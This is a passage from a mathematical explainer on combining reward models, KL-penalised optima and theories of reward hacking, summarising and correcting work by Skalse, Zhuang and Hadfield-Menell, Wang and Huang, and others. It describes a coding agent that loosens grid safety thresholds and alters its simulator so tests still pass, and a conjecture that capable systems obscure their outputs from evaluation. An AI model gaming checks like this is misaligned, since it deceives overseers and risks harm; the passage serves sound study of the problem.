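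If C's rewards rise to (0.6, 0.6), C beats A and B for all weights between 0.4 and 0.6. A compromise response therefore has to be better than a mixture of the extremes to score highest under a weighted sum.

Weights also give poor control over mixtures. In the original table, if the second reward must average at least 0.3, the best policy produces A 70% of the time and B 30%. No weights make this mixture the unique optimum, because equal weights give every mixture of A and B the same score, and any other weights favour A or B alone.

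### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty changes this, because the policy now loses something by abandoning responses that the reference policy often gives. For one prompt, the developer maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r_{\mathbf w}(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $r_{\mathbf w}$ is the weighted sum of rewards. To see why the exact solution given earlier is the best policy, write it as

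$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r_{\mathbf w}(y)/\beta}$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r_{\mathbf w}(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. If we substitute this into the objective, the terms with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and leave

$$\beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

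In the example with C at (0.4, 0.4), equal weights give A and B a score of 0.5 and C a score of 0.4. If the reference policy produces all three responses equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, their probabilities after training are proportional to $e^5$, $e^5$ and $e^4$, or about 148, 148 and 55. The trained policy produces A 42% of the time, B 42% and C 16%. Its average rewards are about (0.48, 0.48), slightly below the (0.5, 0.5) available without the penalty. With $\beta = 0.01$, it would almost never produce C.

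The penalty also makes the policy change gradually with the weights. Without it, the policy switches from always choosing B to always choosing A when the first weight rises past 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a first weight of 0.6, the policy chooses A about 79% of the time.

Let $\pi^*_m$ be the best policy for objective $m$ alone, with the same penalty. Because the weights sum to one, the formula for $\pi^*$ also implies that

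$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \prod_m \pi^*_m(y)^{w_m}$$

Training on a weighted sum thus multiplies the single-objective policies together, whereas a random mixture adds them. Multiplying greatly lowers the probability of a response that one of the policies almost never gives, even if another policy gives it often.

### When a network can't represent every policy

These results assume the policy can be any probability distribution. Real networks have a limited number of parameters and share them across all prompts, which weakens some of the guarantees.

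A policy that maximises a sum with positive weights is still Pareto-optimal among the policies that the network can represent, but the achievable rewards may no longer form a convex set. As an extreme case, imagine a system that must always give the same response to a prompt. It can choose A, B or C but can't mix them, so C at (0.4, 0.4) is now Pareto-optimal, even though no choice of weights gives C the highest weighted sum. Keeping two trained networks and picking one at random for each conversation would restore the missing mixtures, but would require storing both.

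Averaging the parameters of two networks often seems to work, even though it is different from mixing their responses and the theory gives no reason to expect it to. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) describes Rewarded Soups, which trains one network per objective and averages their parameters in different proportions. The resulting policies come close to the Pareto front.

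The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives a target, $\pi^*$, that the network may not be able to represent. The derivation shows that the training objective is then maximized by the representable policy with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, averaged over prompts. That policy may be close to the target on average but far from it on rare prompts. Training may also stop before reaching it, and often shifts the policy towards the rewards that are easiest to raise.

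### A softer "and"

A developer who wants every response to be acceptable on every objective needs a rule that penalises imbalance within a response. Paunova lists multiplying the rewards as one option, because a single low reward then lowers the product. But Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero and can be negative, so their product has no clear meaning.

Wang and colleagues, who subtract the score of a reference response $y_0$ to the same prompt, solve this by turning each difference into a probability before multiplying. In logarithms, the combined reward is

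$$\sum_m \log\sigma\big(r_m(x,y) - r_m(x,y_0)\big)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the probability that a labeler prefers $y$ to the reference response on that objective. If the judgments are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the labeler prefers $y$ on every objective, which is why Wang and colleagues compare it to a logical "and".

Suppose one response is 4 points above the reference on helpfulness and 2 points below it on harmlessness, while another is 1 point above on both. Both sums are 2, but the probability of winning on both objectives is much higher for the second response ($0.73 \times 0.73 \approx 0.53$) than for the first ($0.98 \times 0.12 \approx 0.12$). For the first response, a small gain in harmlessness raises this probability about 49 times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. If the objective were the minimum of the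 two rewards, extra helpfulness would not raise the first response's score at all.

Because the transformation applies to each response before any averaging, it can favor a compromise that a weighted sum never would. Whether it does depends on the scale of the rewards. If the reference response scores 0 on both objectives, A at (1, 0) still narrowly beats C at (0.4, 0.4). If all the rewards are five times as large, A scores −0.70 and C scores −0.25, so C wins. The rule is close to prioritarianism, with objectives in place of people, and the reference response determines how far an objective can fall before it gets priority.

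Wang and colleagues found that this rule did better than adding the original rewards, both when they sampled many responses and kept the highest-scoring one and in reinforcement learning that stayed close to the starting policy. Little reward hacking occurs in those conditions, so they attribute the gain mostly to the "and" effect. Further from the starting policy, the rule also has the advantage of giving little credit for raising a reward that is already high.

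### When the reward leaves something out

No aggregation rule can protect a quality that none of the rewards measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this with a model in which a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but the proxy reward depends on only $J < L$ of them. The person's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute of the state $s$. Possible states must satisfy a resource limit, $C(s) \le 0$. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so increasing one eventually requires reducing another. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value, $b_i$.

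Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every unrewarded attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, and so increase the proxy reward.

They illustrate the problem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with low revenue and engagement and high diversity and well-being:

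| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy reward | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Training on the incomplete reward first raises utility to its highest possible value, then lowers it below its starting level. A developer who checked only the early results would conclude that the reward was working.

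The loss stops at 14.1 here because, under a limit on squares, pushing an attribute below zero would use resources. The general model instead assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources.

### When an omission is costly

Leaving an objective out of the proxy can be harmless. Suppose utility is $2s_1 + s_2$, the limit is $s_1 + s_2 \le 10$, and the proxy rewards only $s_1$. Moving one unit from $s_2$ to $s_1$ adds two units of utility and removes one, so utility keeps rising however far training goes.

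The second theorem gives the conditions under which utility eventually falls below any chosen level $u$, whichever attributes the proxy rewards:

- The possible states with utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set, for every $u$. Loosely, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad.
- At least one unrewarded attribute can fall low enough.

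This is because, even at the state with the highest proxy reward among those with utility of at least $u$, the optimiser can still gain reward by lowering the unrewarded attribute a little and raising a rewarded one. The highest proxy reward overall must therefore lie where utility is below $u$. By the theorem's converse, if the first condition fails, some incomplete proxy has a route to its highest reward along which utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

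Diminishing returns are the most natural reason for the first condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

The condition holds if each sensitivity falls toward zero without ever rising as its attribute grows, if utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms for each attribute, and if raising any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources per unit.

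### Remedies for omission

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that several remedies work if returns also diminish smoothly ($U$ concave and $C$ convex). In one, the system holds all the unrewarded attributes at their current values. If the proxy matches the person's utility for the other attributes, any gain in proxy reward is then an equal gain in utility. This remedy is difficult because the system has to avoid affecting things nobody has listed.

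Alternatively, people can revise the reward as training proceeds. Revision alone isn't enough, because in the worst case the system could destroy much of the diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacted. The only safe choice would be to switch the system off immediately. Revision does help if the system never wastes resources, giving up diversity only as far as revenue or engagement requires. Rewarding the $J$ most sensitive attributes then guarantees an improvement for small enough changes. If people update the reward often enough, repeating this keeps raising utility until the $J+1$ most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

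In the recommender example, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 1/2 at the start, compared with 1/14 for diversity and well-being. The designers were therefore right to reward revenue and engagement at first, but they should have stopped once all four attributes reached 5 and the sensitivities became equal.

Combining both remedies gives the strongest result. If the reward always covers the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system leaves the others unchanged, the process converges to the best possible state. But this requires that people can tell how much they currently value each attribute, including those left out of the reward because they are hard to measure, such as community well-being.

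### Evaluation that covers only some qualities

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion from an older economic model of employees, who neglect the parts of their job that are hard to measure. A system divides a limited amount of effort among $N$ qualities, with diminishing returns to each, but the evaluation rewards only $K$ of them. If quality $i$ has true weight $w_i$ and reward weight $r_i$, the system behaves as if its weight were

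$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i\\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives its behaviour instead of the developer's real goals. Wang and Huang prove that the system then puts less effort into every unevaluated quality than the best allocation would, as long as both allocations give each quality some effort. The overall result is always worse than the best possible.

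The theorem makes some distortion inevitable, but it could be minor. How much worse the outcome is depends on $\lambda$. Suppose two qualities are equally important but only one is evaluated. Its reward weight equals its true weight, and returns on each quality grow with the square root of effort. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the system puts 80% of its effort into the evaluated quality instead of 50%, and the total value is 5% below the best possible. With $\lambda = 0.9$, it puts 99% of its effort there, and the loss is 23%.

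Wang and Huang propose the ratio $\tilde w_i / w_i$ as an index for predicting distortion before deployment, and state that an evaluated quality gets too little effort whenever its ratio is below 1. That second claim is wrong even in the two-quality example. If the reward weight is half the true weight and $\lambda = 0.5$, the evaluated quality has a ratio of 0.75, but it gets 69% of the effort, which is too much. Whether a quality gets too much or too little effort depends on how its ratio compares with those of the other qualities.

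Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation falls behind as systems gain more tools, because every pair of tools can interact. If each tool and each pair adds one quality to check, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluation that covers five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. This follows from their assumptions about how interactions and evaluation budgets grow. They also conclude that the distortion must become more severe, but that doesn't follow. In the square-root example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is 5% when one of two qualities is evaluated and 0.5% when one of 100 is, because the system divides most of its effort among the other 99 in the right proportions.

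A single overall score can cover every quality if it is a weighted sum of them with the right weights, so the description of such a score as covering only one quality is also misleading. The problem comes from qualities that don't affect the score.

Wang and Huang offer only an intuition for their claim that better coverage and a lower $\lambda$ reinforce each other. They also conjecture that beyond some level of capability a system will put effort into making its outputs harder to evaluate, and that greater capability could then leave the developer worse off.

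### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a proxy reward must contain to be safe under extreme optimisation. In their example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and earns rewards for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Both rewards rise, but so does the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The developer could correct this reward once someone noticed the problem, but there may be too many such problems to rule out in advance.

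In their model, the developer fixes a proxy $\hat r$ before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent then maximises it perfectly. True rewards lie between −1 and 1. Let $v_0$ be slightly above the average true reward from optimising a function unrelated to what people want (the average plus half a standard deviation). Performance below a threshold $v$, which is at least $v_0$, counts as catastrophic. Let $p$ be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. To avoid catastrophe on average, the proxy must contain at least

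$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{v_0} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-v_0}\right]$$

bits of information about the true reward. The factor $1/p$ appears because the developer doesn't know which outcomes will be achievable. If any given safe outcome is probably out of reach, the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

With $v = 0.5$, $v_0 = 0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A choice between two responses supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, a large but not impossible number. If $p$ is one in a billion, the minimum rises to 2.3 billion. Marklund and colleagues argue that real systems would need a prohibitive amount of feedback, since an outcome is a long record of future events and a safe plan might have to cover millions or billions of them. Their argument rests on plausible values for these quantities, which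 they don't measure.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. A second version allows known groups of outcomes that share the same reward, but rewards must still be independent across groups. Reward models are useful because they generalise from one response to similar ones, so the bound may be far too high for them.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result about adding a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to the policies that look best before anyone knows the environment or the true reward. If some of those policies may turn out better than others, then for any limit on information, however small, some proxy within the limit, combined with some penalty strength, improves on those starting policies. The proof shows only that such a pair exists, so a developer who already has a reward model can't use the proof to choose the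 penalty strength.

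## When a proxy reward ranks every policy correctly

In the recommender example, the proxy reward rose throughout training, while the value to people rose and then fell. To rule this out in advance, a developer needs a proxy that doesn't form a hackable pair with the true reward. Skalse and colleagues define this relative to a set of policies. Two reward functions, with expected rewards $J_1$ and $J_2$, are hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

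$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Two rewards are unhackable on a set of policies if they never rank two of those policies in opposite orders. A tie doesn't count as a reversal, so one reward may score two policies equally while the other separates them. Skalse and colleagues call a reward trivial if it gives every policy the same score. A trivial reward is therefore unhackable with any other reward, but it is useless for training. They call two rewards equivalent if they rank all the policies in the set the same way, including ties. Equivalent rewards are unhackable too, but to write one down a developer would have to know the whole ranking that people want. A simpler reward that omits some details and still never favours a change for the worse would be much more useful.

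### Leaving out a room

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a household robot that can clean any combination of the attic, bedroom and kitchen. This gives it eight possible policies. Its reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | The attic alone beats the bedroom and kitchen together by 1 to 0 on the proxy, but loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward |
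| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | The attic and bedroom beat the kitchen by 2 to 1 on the proxy, but lose by 2.5 to 3 on the true reward |

A proxy can safely leave out one of three equally valuable rooms, but not two. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that omissions are harmless if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing the proxy includes. This works when the included rooms are equally valuable but can fail otherwise. Suppose the proxy correctly values the attic at 1 and the bedroom at 1.5, and omits a kitchen worth 0.8. The proxy then ranks the bedroom alone (1.5) above the attic and kitchen together (1), although the attic and kitchen are really worth 1.8. In general, the only reliable check is to compare every pair of sets of rooms.

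Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot doesn't choose at random. Suppose the robot in the first row can also toss a coin. Cleaning the attic half the time and doing nothing otherwise earns 0.5 on average on both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order, so the pair of rewards is now hackable.

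### Expected reward is linear in behaviour

To see why randomness makes such a difference, it helps to describe a policy by how often it does each thing. The occupancy measure, which Skalse and colleagues call discounted visit counts, does this for every state $s$ and action $a$:

$$F^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later steps count for less. With $\gamma = 0.5$, an agent that repeats one action in one state forever has a count of $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$ there. If the action earns 3 each time, the agent's total is $3 \times 2 = 6$. The same multiplication works for any policy:

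$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

Expected reward is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure, with the rewards as coefficients. For a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, the occupancy measure is the list of response probabilities.

In longer tasks, the way a policy randomises affects its occupancy measure. If an agent in a hallway tosses a coin once and then keeps going left or right, its occupancy measure is the average of those for "always left" and "always right". If it tosses a new coin at every step, it wanders around the middle, so its occupancy measure is different.

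### Why there is no safe simplification on the full set of policies

The main theorem in Skalse and colleagues' paper concerns policies that choose actions based only on the current state. If a set of such policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the whole set are equivalent on it. In an open set, every policy can change its action probabilities slightly in any direction and still belong to the set. The set of all such policies contains an open set. Therefore, for any non-trivial proxy that doesn't match the true ranking exactly, some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. The paper's abstract overstates the result by saying that two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, since equivalent rewards are also unhackable.

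The proof is easiest for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose two non-trivial rewards are unhackable. Some policy must be best under both, because otherwise the best policy for one reward and the best for the other would form a reversal. Likewise, some policy must be worst under both. Let $\pi_\lambda$ follow the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst with probability $1-\lambda$. Its expected reward rises steadily with $\lambda$ under both rewards, so any other policy $\pi$ ties with some mixture under each. If $\pi$ tied with $\pi_{0.4}$ under the first reward and $\pi_{0.7}$ under the second, it would be worse than $\pi_{0.55}$ under the first and better under the second, which is a reversal. Each policy must therefore tie with the same mixture under both rewards. This puts it at the same fraction of the distance from worst to best under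 each, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

An agent without memory can't follow these mixtures, so Skalse and colleagues use the geometry of occupancy measures. One version of the argument takes $u_1$ and $u_2$ to be the directions in which each reward rises fastest as the occupancy measure changes, with an angle $\theta$ between them. Consider a small step in the direction

$$d = \frac{u_1}{\lVert u_1\rVert} - \frac{u_2}{\lVert u_2\rVert}$$

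A step along $d$ changes the first reward in proportion to $u_1\cdot d = \lVert u_1\rVert(1-\cos\theta)$ and the second in proportion to $u_2\cdot d = -\lVert u_2\rVert(1-\cos\theta)$. Unless $\theta$ is zero, the first rises and the second falls. In an open set, a small enough step from any point stays inside the set, so the rewards are unhackable only if they point in exactly the same direction, which makes them equivalent.

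The theorem rules out some proxies that never put two individual responses in the wrong order. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 6 and 10, and the proxy only records whether a response is acceptable, giving 0, 1 and 1. A policy that always gives the middle response earns 1 on the proxy and 6 on the true reward. A policy that gives the best response 80% of the time and the worst 20% earns 0.8 on the proxy and 8.2 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

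The theorem still applies if we consider only the policies that training is likely to produce. It covers the set of policies within $\varepsilon$ of the highest achievable reward, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. It also covers the set of nearly deterministic policies, which in every state give some action a probability of at least $\delta$, for any $\delta < 1$. The theorem applies to both sets because they contain open sets. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse's later summary of the paper, adds the set of policies sufficiently close to a given base policy. Keeping a model near its reference policy can therefore limit the damage from a bad proxy, but a hackable pair remains hackable.

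### Choosing from a finite set

Unhackability is easier to achieve when the set of policies is finite, as it is for deterministic policies in a finite environment or for a developer choosing among ten saved versions of a model. For any true reward and any finite set of policies whose occupancy measures don't all lie on one line, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable with the true reward but not equivalent to it.

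We can find such a reward by gradually changing a non-trivial true reward into its negative. By the end, every strict ranking has reversed, so at some point two policies that started with different scores must tie for the first time. The reward at that first tie has not yet reversed any ranking. This method fails only if all the policies tie at once, which would make the reward trivial.

Skalse and colleagues originally required only that the set contain two different occupancy measures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this isn't enough. Suppose three versions of a model give response A 0%, 30% and 100% of the time, and response B otherwise. Any reward ranks them in this order, in reverse, or equally, so two non-trivial rewards are either equivalent or hackable. The extra condition excludes this case, and most realistic sets of policies satisfy it.

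The theorem has limited practical use because the safe proxy it guarantees is constructed from the true reward. In his summary, Skalse calls the result "unlikely to be very helpful in practice", since the proxy can be little more than a slightly altered copy of the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues also study simplifications, which are proxies that preserve every tie between policies under the true reward and may add new ones. Each tie in the true reward fixes a direction along which the simplification must stay constant. A non-trivial simplification exists only if the occupancy measures still vary in at least two independent directions after these are removed. If only one remains, only the scale of the reward can change.

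If the cleaning robot's reward must be a sum over rooms, it can vary in three directions, one for each room. When the rooms are worth 1, 2 and 4, no two sets of rooms tie, and ignoring the attic is a valid simplification. When all three rooms are worth 1, a simplification must preserve the ties between them, which removes two directions and leaves no non-trivial simplification. The proxy with rewards 1, 1 and 0 is still unhackable, but it isn't a simplification because it gives the attic and the kitchen different rewards when they are worth the same.

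According to a corollary in the paper, a non-trivial simplification exists whenever there are at least two policies and no ties among them. This needs the same correction, since two policies have only one distinction to remove, and removing it would make the simplification trivial.

### What this requires of the weights

These results apply directly to training on several objectives. Suppose the true reward is a sum of $M$ component rewards with weights $w^*_m$, and the proxy sums the same components with weights $w_m$. Suppose also that the components are independent, meaning that $\sum_m c_m J_m(\pi)$ is the same for every policy only if every $c_m$ is zero.

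If the proxy is to rank all policies correctly, it must be equivalent to the true reward. Two linear functions that rank all policies identically can differ only by a positive factor $k$ and a constant $c$, so

$$J(\pi) = k\,J^*(\pi) + c \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(w_m - k\,w^*_m\big)J_m(\pi) = c \;\text{ for every } \pi$$

By independence, every bracket is zero, so $w_m = k\,w^*_m$. The proxy weights must be a positive multiple of the true weights, and if both sets sum to one, they must be identical. Proxy weights of 0.51 and 0.49 form a hackable pair with true weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and so does any proxy that gives zero weight to something people care about.

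This makes the lack of a common unit between learned rewards more serious. The developer who unintentionally gave harmlessness about three times as much influence as helpfulness would misrank some policies even if both reward models were perfect.

If the components are not independent, many sets of weights can give the same ranking. For example, if one component always equals the sum of two others, the developer can move weight between that component and the other two without changing the total.

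Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the general condition for tasks with many steps. Two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over a whole run, these terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state.
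- Redistribution over next states changes which outcomes of an action earn the reward without changing the action's average reward. For example, paying 10 for winning a fair coin toss and nothing for losing is the same, on average, as paying 5 either way.

When a policy gives a single response to each prompt, potential shaping adds the same constant to the rewards of all possible responses to a prompt. Comparisons don't determine this constant, but this is harmless.

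### A reversal that does no harm

In one example, response $a$ has rewards (1, 0), $b$ has (0, 1) and $c$ has (0, 0). The true weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the proxy weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

| Policy | Expected true reward | Expected proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ half the time, otherwise $c$ | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| $b$ 60% of the time, otherwise $c$ | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Always $a$ | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Always $b$ | 0.50 | 0.40 |

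The proxy and the true reward rank the first two policies in opposite orders, so the rewards form a hackable pair. But the best policy under the proxy always gives $a$, which is also optimal under the true reward. A developer who optimised this proxy completely would lose no true reward.

If training followed the exact solution under a KL penalty, stopping early would do no harm either. In this example, the true reward is half the probability that the policy doesn't give $c$. Since $c$ has the lowest proxy reward, its probability can only fall as $\beta$ decreases, so the true reward can only rise. The reversal would matter only if the optimiser departed from the exact solution and moved from the second policy in the table to the first.

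Wrong weights can do damage in other cases. If $b$ scored 1.2 on the second objective, its true reward would be 0.6 and its proxy reward 0.48. The proxy would still rank $a$ higher, and complete optimisation would lose 0.1 of true reward. Hackability is the same in both cases, so a developer can't use it to tell which one applies.

### Whether the definition is too strict

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". One reason is that it is symmetric, so a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward counts against the proxy even if training would never find that policy. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely. Simple policies of this kind are more worrying because a model might learn one early in training. The developer might then trust the proxy, and the true reward could fall later.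 They suggest counting only reversals above a certain size, or weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. Their results also cover only finite environments, with rewards that depend on the current state and action.

They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The claim that they are hackable is well supported, since a learned reward will almost never match the true ranking exactly, but the theorem doesn't imply that such a reward can't be safely optimized, as the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$ shows. They themselves write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the stronger claim, is to use a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validate the policy before deploying it.

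They also conclude that a reward for a narrow task, such as a robot's cleaning, is bound to be hackable when treated as a proxy for people's broader values, because it gives no weight to most of what people care about. This is a good reason not to treat a narrow reward as safe merely because it is simple, though the size of the risk depends on what the robot can do.

Laidlaw and colleagues consider unhackability too restrictive a standard, since only a rescaled copy of the true reward meets it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, add that knowing a pair is hackable isn't enough to tell whether the trained policy will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. They measure performance against two reference points. The baseline value is what people would get if the developer never deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what they would get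 from events unrelated to their preferences, such as a city in the game Minecraft turning into a random arrangement of blocks. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the baseline, while an agent that undoes most of what people have built falls close to the orthogonal value. A reversal in the ranking of policies could lead to either outcome.

Skalse and Abate offer a graded measure of the difference between two rewards. It removes the effects of potential shaping and redistribution, rescales each reward to the same length, and measures the distance $d$ between the results. If policy $\pi_2$ earns at least as much proxy reward as $\pi_1$, then

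$$J^*(\pi_1) - J^*(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\Big(\max_\pi J^*(\pi) - \min_\pi J^*(\pi)\Big)\,d$$

where $U$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for the worst possible loss to be small. In the three-response example, their standard version gives a distance of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst possible loss there is a third of the full range of true reward, which happens when a policy that always gives $b$ changes to one that gives $a$ two thirds of the time and $c$ otherwise. The proxy reward is 0.4 both times, while the true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Computing the distance requires knowing the true reward, so the measure is more useful for analysing methods than for checking a particular proxy.

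### Errors in a world model

An agent can also misrank policies when its reward is exactly right if it plans with a world model, a learned prediction of how the environment will respond to each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if, for some pair of policies, the one that does better under the model's predictions does worse in the real environment.

Expected reward isn't linear in the transition probabilities, so Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over to world models. The new proof compares how the two expected rewards change as the policy changes. If some small change raises one and lowers the other, the two rankings disagree. If no such change exists anywhere in an open set, the rankings must be identical. The same conclusion therefore holds for world models as for rewards, with the original theorem about rewards as a special case.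 The result for finite sets doesn't extend to world models. In one example with three policies, every possible world model produces the same ranking, so no pair of models is unexploitable without being equivalent.

The paper also gives a limit on the size of reversals. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and the predicted probability of any set of next states is never wrong by more than $\delta$. Let $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. Then no two policies can be in opposite orders by more than

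$$h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\,\delta}$$

under both the model and the real environment. With $\delta = 0.001$, the limit is 0.09 for a horizon of 10 steps, where the highest possible total is 10. For a horizon of 100 steps it is 9, out of a possible 100. Planning ten times as far ahead therefore makes the limit about ten times larger even as a share of the total.

The same reasoning gives a less strict standard for weights. If $J$ and $J^*$ never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, they can't rank two policies in opposite orders with a gap of more than $\varepsilon$ under each, because the two gaps add up to at most $2\varepsilon$. When every component reward lies between 0 and 1 and both sets of weights sum to one, $\varepsilon$ is at most half the sum of the absolute weight errors. For weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.5 and 0.5, this is 0.1. A gain in proxy reward of more than 0.2 therefore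 guarantees that the true reward rises, while a smaller gain can lower the true reward, but by less than 0.2. These limits assume that the component rewards are accurate and only the weights are wrong. A reward model that scores some unfamiliar response far too high can cause a much larger loss, even with perfect weights.

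## Limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point

A reward model is usually most accurate on responses like those in its training data, but optimisation moves the policy towards the highest-scoring responses, including ones the data hardly cover. Developers can make the reward model more accurate or limit how far the policy moves. Neither produces a correct ranking of all policies, but both can help achieve weaker aims, such as small regret or true reward no lower than the reference policy's.

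### Low average error can allow large regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study when an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. Let $D$ be the distribution of states and actions (for a chatbot, prompts and responses) in the reward model's training data. The model's error is the average over $D$ of $|R - R^*|$, the gap between its reward $R$ and the true reward $R^*$, divided by the range of $R^*$. They scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call $D$ safe for an error $\varepsilon$ and a regret $L$ if every reward model with error at most $\varepsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below $L$.

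If $D$ gives every state and action some probability, a small enough error is always safe. Without a penalty for moving, it is enough that

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{range} J^*}{\operatorname{range} R^*}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L$$

The minimum makes this bound very strict. For single responses to one prompt, the factors involving $\gamma$ and the ranges equal 1. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million and the developer wants a regret below 0.1, the average error must be below $7 \times 10^{-8}$ of the range. Real responses are much rarer than this. Even if each token has a probability of one half, a particular 100-token response has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. No condition of this form could be looser by more than a factor of $\sqrt2$.

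For a fixed error, failures are easy to construct. If a bad policy's behaviour makes up less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, a reward model can give that behaviour the highest possible reward, be exactly right everywhere else, and still have an average error below $\varepsilon$. The bad policy is then optimal under that reward model. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that answers a dangerous request with a cat emoji in place of every space. Labelers would almost never see such an answer, so a large mistake in its reward would hardly affect the training error.

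Collecting different data may rule out some bad policies but allow others. If at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies behave in completely different ways, where $\varepsilon$ is the error, every data distribution is unsafe because it can't give all of them enough probability. With an error of 1%, a hundred distinct styles of harmful answer would make every distribution unsafe.

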